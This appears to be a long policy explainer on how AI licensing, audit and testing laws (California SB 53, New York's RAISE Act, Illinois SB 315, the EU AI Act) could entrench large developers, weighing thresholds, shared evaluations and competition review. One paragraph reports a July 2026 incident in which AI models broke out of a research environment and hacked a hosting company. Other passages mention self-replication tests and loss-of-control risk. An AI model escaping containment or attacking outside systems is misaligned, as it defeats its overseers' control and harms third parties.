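# Keeping AI licensing and audit rules from entrenching large developers: thresholds, shared evaluations, research exemptions and competition review

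## How AI licensing and audit rules work, and how they can favour large firms

AI licensing and audit rules place safety duties on the companies developing the most capable AI models. Some rules only require a developer to publish information. Others require it to allow an outside audit of its conduct, test its models for dangerous abilities, or get a public authority's permission before training, using or releasing a model. California enacted the first such American statute, SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union's AI Act covers many of the same companies. The three American laws focus on rare, very large harms. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, for example by giving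 expert-level help with a biological weapon.

Complying takes money, staff and time, and much of that burden is the same for a small firm as for a large one. A rule written for safety can therefore cause entrenchment, a lasting loss of competition because new firms find it harder to enter or grow. Legislators are aware of this problem. In the findings at the head of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they call for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

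### The ladder of duties

The three state laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The laws use compute and revenue to determine each developer's obligations, though experts dispute how well these measures identify risky models.

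Disclosure rules are the least demanding. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. The report must give a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A model card, the fact sheet that developers commonly publish with a release, is enough. Large frontier developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how they respond if it does, and how they protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their own models internally. A large developer that departs from its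 framework faces a penalty, but the developer writes the framework and so chooses how strict its commitments are.

An audit is an outside check on whether a developer meets its duties and keeps its commitments. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes requiring audits as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Illinois adopted an audit requirement in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the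 auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit assesses compliance, so an auditor who found that a developer had faithfully followed a weak framework would apparently have to report that it had complied.

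New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, required third-party auditors when it was introduced, and California's expert working group recommended audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Neither state's final law included them. California has since begun to regulate auditors through two statutes of September 2026, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone outside it from performing covered audits after that date. The provisions Xinhua describes govern who may audit and to what standard, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests a new duty to be audited.

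Mandatory testing examines the model rather than the company's procedures. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm). Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, a lower threshold than the American one, but a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This testing requires secure computing and specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and a developer has to repeat it as its models change.

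A licence is the strictest of these rules because a developer must wait for an authority's permission. Under the others, it may go ahead and answer afterwards for any failure. None of the four laws creates a licence, but New York legislators have drafted a bill that would. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023) provides for registering and licensing high-risk advanced AI systems, and the legislature's record shows it in committee. The RAISE Act requires registration, which somewhat resembles a licence. Under its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the firm's identity, addresses, major owners and contacts, but includes no assessment of the model. Illinois has copied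 this registration requirement.

### The rules in force or about to start

New York's RAISE Act was first signed in December 2025 and reached its final version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained its powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August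 2026).

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 FLOP); heavier duties above $500 million revenue | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: safety framework, risk summaries | Attorney General; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
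| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same tests; models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also registration every two years | Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register | Morrison Foerster |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same tests | As New York, with yearly registration. Large: framework and annual independent audit from 2028 | Attorney General; state emergency management agency | As New York | Illinois General Assembly |
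| EU AI Act, fines possible since August 2026 | General-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Maldonado for coverage; Articles 55 and 101 for duties and fines |

A developer cannot avoid the state laws by moving. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which includes every major frontier developer in the world. Illinois does give developers some time before its audit duty applies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever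 is later.

Smaller frontier developers must provide transparency and incident reports, but in all three statutes the clause that sets the million-dollar penalties names only large frontier developers.

### How a fixed cost favours scale

Suppose compliance costs every covered firm a fixed amount F each year, plus a fraction v of its revenue R. The total as a share of revenue is F/R + v. Larger firms have an advantage because F/R shrinks as revenue grows, while v is the same for every firm.

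If F is $5 million a year and v is ignored, a firm earning $100 million spends 5% of its revenue on compliance and a firm earning $10 billion spends 0.05%, a hundredfold difference. At $500 million in revenue, where the heavier state duties begin, the share is 1%, still twenty times the large firm's. The $5 million figure is illustrative, but several of the duties do have roughly fixed costs, like F. A safety framework takes about as much work to write whether a million people use the model or a hundred million do. Testing costs depend mostly on how many models a firm releases and how dangerous they might be, so a firm with one capable model and few customers pays nearly the full cost of testing that model.

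Penalties can also favour large firms. New York's maximum penalty of $3 million is 0.6% of revenue for a firm with $500 million in revenue and 0.03% for one with $10 billion. The European maximum is proportional to turnover for larger firms, but it is fixed at €15 million for firms with turnover below €500 million. For a firm with €100 million in turnover, that is 15% of turnover.

Revenue is an imperfect measure, though, because investors may fund a young AI company for years while it earns little. For such a company, it matters more how large compliance costs are relative to its other spending. The original RAISE Act set a $100 million floor on the computing cost of a covered model. A fixed compliance cost of $5 million would add 5% to the cost of one training run of that size. At that level, the cost of computing probably keeps out more rivals than the cost of an audit. The fixed cost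 would matter more if the rules reached well below the frontier, or if training at the frontier became much cheaper.

### Other routes from regulation to entrenchment

Overlapping laws multiply the fixed cost. After a single serious incident, a developer active in California, New York and Illinois must notify the California authority within 15 days and the other two within 72 hours. Each law allows compliance with an equivalent federal standard to satisfy some or all of its duties, but none accepts compliance with another state's law instead.

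Delay harms developers in addition to the cost of paperwork. The state laws cause little delay because a developer may publish its transparency report on the day of release, but a licence requirement would cause more. A start-up spending $10 million a month that waited six months for approval would spend $60 million before its new model earned anything, while an established rival could fund itself from sales of its existing models. Audits can also cause delay if auditors are scarce. California's registry may improve audit quality, but if few firms register, developers could face queues and higher prices, and large customers would probably be served first.

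Uncertainty about future duties is also harder on a firm that cannot maintain a legal department to track them. New York's new AI oversight office may add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the governor had said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". By mid-November the office had opened registration and the Attorney General had announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A developer planning a 2028 model therefore knows who will enforce the law but only part of what it will require. Coverage may also change, since California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update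 the definitions in SB 53.

Incumbents can also shape the standards that everyone else must meet. All three state laws require developers to explain in a framework how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, though the field has few. Firms already at the frontier are best placed to set both. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks before the law made them compulsory, so they had done much of the required work in advance. A new entrant starts from nothing and may have to adopt procedures that suit a company many times its size.

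Discretionary approval is the last way these rules can favour large firms, and it arises mainly under the strictest rules. When an official must judge whether a model is safe enough under a vague standard, a developer has an advantage if it employs former regulators, has won approvals before and can sustain months of correspondence. US federal approvals of model releases made this a practical concern in 2026. The EU's rebuttable presumption creates a milder form of the problem, because a developer that wants to avoid the heavier duties must persuade the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced.

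### Entrenchment and capture

Critics of AI regulation often use "entrenchment" and "regulatory capture" interchangeably. Capture occurs when regulation is bent to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Entrenchment concerns a rule's effect on competition, and either can happen without the other. A legislature that ignored every lobbyist could still entrench the largest frontier developers by imposing a $5 million audit on all of them. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 emerged weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. If the lobbying served the firms at the public's expense, that was capture, but lighter duties do little to shut out smaller rivals.

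A large developer's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence, by itself, of its motives. OpenAI backed both of California's 2026 audit laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that a California-specific regime would add to regulatory fragmentation. OpenAI's position is equally consistent with wanting rivals to bear costs it can easily afford, thinking audits are useful, or preferring predictable rules. Whatever the motive, regulatory capture and fixed compliance costs need different remedies. Conflict-of-interest rules and independent expert staff guard against capture but do not reduce fixed costs.

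### Four ways to limit the effect, and where people disagree

Four design tools address entrenchment more directly:

- A symmetric threshold puts the same duties on every developer whose model reaches it, whatever the developer's size, age, country or release method.
- Shared evaluation infrastructure gives many developers access to tests, secure computing, staff and standards that they pay for in common or that the public funds.
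- A research exemption frees defined, lower-risk research from some or all of the duties, as New York already does for academic research at its accredited colleges and universities.
- Competition review gives a competition authority a formal part in designing the regime and in checking its effects on the market.

These tools can conflict. A symmetric threshold prevents large firms from winning special treatment, but it also imposes the full duties on a small firm with a very capable model. That firm then needs shared facilities far more than it would under a revenue test.

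The deepest disagreement is over which developers to regulate and how strictly. Some writers would stop at lighter rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The three state legislatures have reserved the heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on capability. Maldonado also wants a definition tied to capability, arguing that one that is too broad imposes a "compliance tax" on harmless models, while one that is too narrow lets dangerous models through. The disagreement is partly about values, in particular how much competition to give up for how much safety, but much of it is factual. People disagree about how large compliance costs are relative to the cost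 of computing, whether tests can measure capability well enough for the results to have legal consequences, and whether officials can treat start-ups and large firms alike. They also disagree about who should pay for evaluations, which research is safe enough to exempt, and whether a competition authority should be able to block a safety rule or only comment on it.

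## The case against licensing AI developers

Opponents of licensing argue that it will protect established developers however carefully legislators draft it. Much of the argument took shape in response to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who asked a US Senate subcommittee for licensing on 16 May 2023. His plan had three parts, according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit compliance. When Senator Peter Welch compared this to licensing nuclear reactors, Altman called it a great analogy.

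Altman anticipated the objection about competition by asking that regulation focus on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. He warned against burdens that his company could handle but a smaller one could not. Under his proposal, start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold would face lighter rules. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who testified beside him, also wanted a safety review before mass release, like the review of new drugs. But Marcus listed regulatory capture among the dangers of a new agency, which might do little for safety while imposing burdens that only big companies could bear.

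Critics of licensing doubted Altman's motives. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That'll Totally Work* (2023) described a familiar tactic in which technology executives avoid opposing regulation openly and promote the version they prefer. *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, pointed out that OpenAI was already an incumbent with billions in support. It also warned that a government able to withhold a licence could use that power to influence what an AI product may say. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested at a Paris summit that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

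### Wheeler's lesson from radio licences

From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he argues that a licence is first of all an act of exclusion, since nobody without one may enter the business. Broadcast licences came with public duties to promote diverse voices, competition and fairness. Over time the industry persuaded government to weaken or drop many of those duties, while the licensees kept their protection from rivals. The profits from their market position gave them political influence, which they used to defend that position.

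Wheeler also doubts that AI licences could be enforced. The FCC once shut down a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He likewise expects "pirate AI", because open-source models are free to download and easy to modify. A licence for the largest models would not cover these, so it could restrict competition among the largest models without preventing much of the harm from open-source ones.

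The comparison with radio is imperfect because an AI regulator could license every developer that passed its tests. The FCC has to limit the number of radio licences because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, and much of a licence's value comes from that scarcity. Wheeler's account of how lobbying weakens duties applies to AI with little adjustment, but his account of quasi-monopoly applies only if the tests are so expensive or slow that few firms pass.

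### Sacks and the "DMV for AI"

David Sacks criticizes licensing mainly for its expense and delay. Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers. His main target is Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which he accused in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). In August 2026 he said a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. He argued that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, while China would not impose the same delay on its own developers. He has also applied the objection to his own side. When the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 in June, Sacks publicly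 warned against restricting access to advanced models (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that most people support licensing drivers, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He accepts that large chains probably comply more easily. But a restaurant inspection is quick and costs little compared with opening a restaurant, and nobody yet knows whether testing a frontier model will be quick and cost little compared with developing one.

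Venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya cautioned that excessive restrictions could drive investment out of the United States, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford independent testing. If the rules also suppressed open models, he says, small firms that cannot train their own would have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic. He compares this to letting the makers of branded drugs design the approval process for generics.

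Licensing fits open-weight models badly. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. An official who would be blamed for a mistake therefore has a reason to refuse open release, or to demand conditions that an open developer cannot meet, such as monitoring users.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

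The economist George Stigler set out the economic logic behind these complaints in 1971. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A politically powerful industry would seek rules rather than cash, he reasoned, because existing firms would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted, whereas controlling entry lets them keep the gains. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and that regulation will often slow the growth of new firms. For example, America's airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking firms fell for decades while the freight they carried grew immensely.

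Stigler's study of truck weight limits is closer to AI safety rules, because the limits had a real public purpose, which was to protect roads from damage by heavy trucks. He compared the limits that American states had set by the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where roads were better, but also where farmers owned more trucks and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the railway.

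Stigler's general claim is probably too strong. A critique in ProMarket, published fifty years after his article, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, summarised by the Conversable Economist (2022), in which rules that improve health or safety can still favour large firms, as when drug approval costs fall hardest on small innovators. Critics of AI licensing need only this milder version, because licensing could entrench large developers even if they had not captured the regulator.

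### How a licence could come to protect incumbents

The first of four steps in the critics' argument is that the firms with most at stake help to write the rule. Anthropic's head of federal affairs confirmed in October 2026 that the company had drafted a federal AI safety bill and shared it with a small number of congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly edited a White House draft for reviewing frontier models before release, according to SmarterX's summary of a report by The Information. However, helping to write a rule does not guarantee control over it. Anthropic agreed to revise its bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

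The rule then comes to resemble what the leading developers already do, because a regulator needs a workable standard and their practice is the obvious place to find one. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and that he wanted to build on the standards it had developed. When asked whether anyone was qualified to administer his proposed rules, he offered to send recommendations. This can happen without bad faith, since the leading firms may know the most about testing.

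New entrants then have to pay to copy those procedures, and Miller argues that a ten-person start-up, unlike Anthropic, could not staff the work. How much such costs have reduced competition elsewhere is an empirical question.

An exemption for small firms would answer the argument so far, so the claim that licensing protects incumbents "however it is drafted" depends on its last step, that exemptions either limit firms' growth or erode. Americans for Prosperity argues that a start-up that could outcompete OpenAI has a reason to stay below the size at which the full costs begin. Sacks argues that exemptions erode. Anthropic's draft bill treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said this is about 100 times less than the leading models use, and he expects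 the bill eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run at the threshold that costs $20 million today would cost $5 million in four years. The same threshold would then cover much smaller firms without legislators voting to extend it. Sacks also expects voluntary standards to become compulsory.

This is also the least certain step, because small firms have political influence too. Stigler himself found that they have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest American refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. In AI, small developers already benefit from the revenue tests in the three state laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites such exemptions when he says the company's proposals favour smaller rivals. Whether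 these exemptions last will depend partly on legislators continuing to update them.

### What the critics would do instead

Some critics would add few or no duties specific to AI. Americans for Prosperity wants existing agencies to enforce existing laws first, and notes that four of them, including the Federal Trade Commission, promised to do so shortly before the 2023 hearing. Sacks often takes a similar position. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if they wished, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or an approval process. He argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he does not reject every special rule. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that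 some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable" if they applied only to true frontier companies. While in the White House he also sought a common national standard, because start-ups would struggle to comply with fifty state regimes.

Other critics accept new legal duties and object only to making developers ask permission first. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, proposing a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred that Congress regulate uses. It would define the riskiest uses of AI, require companies to assess their effects and test for bias, and make sure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Developers could then build general models freely, and the strictest duties would begin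 when someone used a model in, say, an election. Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that this is difficult because the same tool can write a harmless joke or help with election fraud. The American Enterprise Institute also prefers mandated transparency to licensing.

Wheeler would regulate the most. He supports a new federal agency with power to enforce standards, and calls Altman's plan two-thirds right. The standards would cover a product's effects, not its design. His example is the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo, which had to meet FCC limits on radio interference, although the FCC did not care how the toy worked. He wants such standards for every AI provider, including those too small to need a licence under Altman's plan. Depending on what the standards required, some small developers could have more duties under Wheeler's alternative than under the licensing scheme he rejects.

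### Whether liability comes too late

Supporters of prior approval reply that courts act only after the harm. Marcus told Hawley that litigation can take a decade or more, and that existing law has gaps where nobody knows which rules apply. The problem is more serious for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million. A developer worth $2 billion can lose at most that amount, so its expected liability is at most $2 million, a fiftieth of the expected harm. The gap is wider for the small firms the critics want to protect. Compulsory insurance would narrow it, but an insurer would want to inspect the model and charge for the risk, which would bring back some of the cost of entry. And no payment can reverse mass deaths or a permanent loss of control over an AI system.

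The critics answer that liability also helps prevent harm, because companies take care to avoid being sued. Hawley asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion claim. This argument is strong when the company is large and a court can trace the harm to its product, but weaker when the company is small or the harm exceeds any company's assets. Sacks also disputes how likely such harms are. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He argues that prior approval is itself a danger because frontier AI is too powerful to centralise in a few hands.

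An incident in July 2026 offers some support to both sides. OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. Sacks could say that the company corrected itself without a licensing agency, but it did so only after the break-in. Because the break-in happened during research, neither rules on how customers use AI nor a licence covering only release would have applied.

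Liability and checks before release can also work together. The European Union's AI Act requires testing, and from 9 December 2026 the EU will apply strict liability to standalone software, so people harmed by a defective product will not have to prove negligence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an American framework under which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, must evaluate each frontier model before release but cannot block it, with liability for severe harms as a backstop. If the Center misses its deadline, the developer may release the model, which would prevent the indefinite queues that Sacks fears. But the Institute warns that the requirement will be effective only if the Center has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

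## The case for binding only the largest developers

Some people who want binding duties would place them only on a handful of large firms. Building a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, puts the number of firms in the United States that can afford this at five to ten. If the gravest risks come from those firms, rules aimed at them would cover most of the danger while leaving start-ups free to experiment. Regulators also have few technical staff, and a short list of companies would let them concentrate on the ones that matter most.

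### Anthropic's scope clause

Anthropic (2026) gave this view precise numbers in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. Its proposed duties apply only to a developer that meets both of these criteria:

- It develops AI models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP.
- It earns more than $500 million in annual AI-derived revenue, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

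The clause therefore covers developers that meet the compute threshold and either the revenue or the spending threshold. It differs in three ways from the state laws, which also reserve their heaviest duties for firms with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's compute threshold is ten times lower, its revenue test counts only revenue from AI rather than a company's whole revenue, and its spending test can cover a firm that sells nothing.

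A developer inside this scope would have to test its models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. It would publish a risk report at least every six months, certify each year that it had followed its own safety framework, and hire an outside evaluator. Anthropic also wants some way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and offers legislators several options. Fines would scale with worldwide revenue, so they would not burden the smallest covered firms most, as flat penalties do.

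A year earlier, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gave two examples of a cutoff: annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion. The company said it had discussed these figures internally, and it asked start-ups to comment. The 2026 clause kept the $1 billion for research, dropped capital spending and raised the revenue figure fivefold. A firm with $300 million in AI revenue and $600 million in research spending would have been covered under the 2025 example but not under the 2026 clause. The 2026 duties are heavier than those in the 2025 proposal, which mainly required disclosure, and the higher revenue cutoff partly offsets that burden.

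Anthropic wants a government agency to review these criteria at least once a year, and it accepts that a capability threshold may become necessary if dangerous models need less compute to train.

### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for regulating firms rather than models. They begin with the weakness of rules triggered by a model's properties. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That same month, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly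 than their methods, and legislators without technical training can follow it more easily.

A law could instead impose duties on developers whose models have specified dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that nobody yet agrees on how to measure many of these capabilities, and that such a trigger would discourage companies from looking for dangerous behaviour in their models, since finding it might bring duties on them. Under a spending trigger, a company's duties don't depend on what it finds.

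They also argue that some dangers extend beyond any single model. A company might guard an important training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might have one model that is very capable of acting on its own but knows nothing about dangerous biology, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. Using the two together could be riskier than using either alone. Rules about how a company conducts its whole business could cover these cases, which rules about individual models would miss.

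Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates many financial firms as firms because their products change constantly and a failure inside the company can quickly make a safe product dangerous. It regulates medicines one at a time because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. AI models change after release, through new training and new software around them, so regulators applying a law based on models must keep deciding when a changed model counts as a new one. A law based on firms could instead require them to report at regular intervals and whenever they make a decision likely to make their systems much more capable or more dangerous.

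Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on "covered artificial intelligence research and development". That term means work on models intended to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a firm that built only a system for processing insurance claims would not count. Counting planned spending brings a fast-growing firm under the law before it has spent the money. They offer the definition as an illustration and accept others, such as a test based only on computing costs or a combined test that also requires a large training run, as Anthropic's 2026 clause does.

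This argument determines which developers to regulate, but not how strictly. Ball and Ramakrishnan list duties ranging from simple disclosure to the operating licences and constant inspection that nuclear plants face, but do not choose among them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are fairly confident that a company could not escape the rule by splitting its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. They argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that the split would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. But they admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to the risk that dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Firms too small for the rule could then build something that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. They suggest a separate regime if only a manageable number of firms can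 build such models, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if many can. Restricting who may possess or use powerful models might also work, but they worry about the harm to personal liberty and doubt that it would succeed without close cooperation between countries.

### OpenAI's promise to start-ups

OpenAI endorsed the same general aim in June 2026 but supplied no numbers. In its blueprint for a federal law, the company promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups and to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Each main duty has its own trigger. Annual audits would fall on "large frontier developers". OpenAI does not define that term, but it wants Congress to build on the three state laws that do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate "the most capable frontier models" before release. Periodic technical assessments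 would apply to developers above "specified capability thresholds", but OpenAI does not say what those thresholds should be.

These differences matter to a start-up with little revenue. If Congress copied the states' definition of a large developer, the start-up would escape the audit, but its model might still be capable enough to need the federal evaluation and the periodic assessments. The Center could not block a release, but the firm would still have to prepare for the tests and wait for the results. OpenAI expects developers to hire their own auditors and Congress to fund the Center, but it does not say who would pay for the assessments or for a small firm's preparation.

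In the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan calls the protection for start-ups "asserted rather than engineered". She agrees that narrow rules are lighter on small firms than rules for everyone, but she compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. Whether these requirements keep anyone out depends on where the threshold sits and who pays, both of which OpenAI left open.

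### Two test cases

Two hypothetical developers show how much the wording matters. One is a well-funded start-up with no revenue, whose model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The other is a large company with $5 billion in AI revenue and $2 billion in annual research spending, whose model shows no dangerous abilities in any test. The table varies the start-up's spending and the size of each training run, and assumes that all research spending goes towards general-purpose AI.

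| Developer | Training compute | California SB 53 | Anthropic, 2026 | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous start-up spending $400 million | 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties only | Not covered | Not covered |
| Dangerous start-up spending $1.2 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties only | Covered | Covered |
| Dangerous start-up spending $1.2 billion | 5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
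| Harmless large company | 2 × 10^26 | All duties | Covered | Covered |
| Harmless large company | 5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The "or" in Anthropic's clause means that it covers the start-up in the second row, which has no sales and would never meet a pure revenue test but spends enough on research to qualify. The "and" exempts the third start-up, because an efficient training method has kept it below 10^25 FLOP. Replacing the "and" with another "or" would cover all three start-ups, but it would also cover companies that earn $500 million from AI products without training a large model of their own, which the size test is mainly meant to exclude.

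The first row is the hardest case for this position. The start-up has a dangerous model and $400 million a year to spend, enough to pay for serious testing, yet it would have no duties under either proposal. California would at least require it to publish a transparency report and disclose serious incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a more recent Anthropic draft of a federal bill, which would displace some state AI laws. If Congress adopted the framework's scope and displaced California's reporting rules, this start-up could have fewer duties than it has now.

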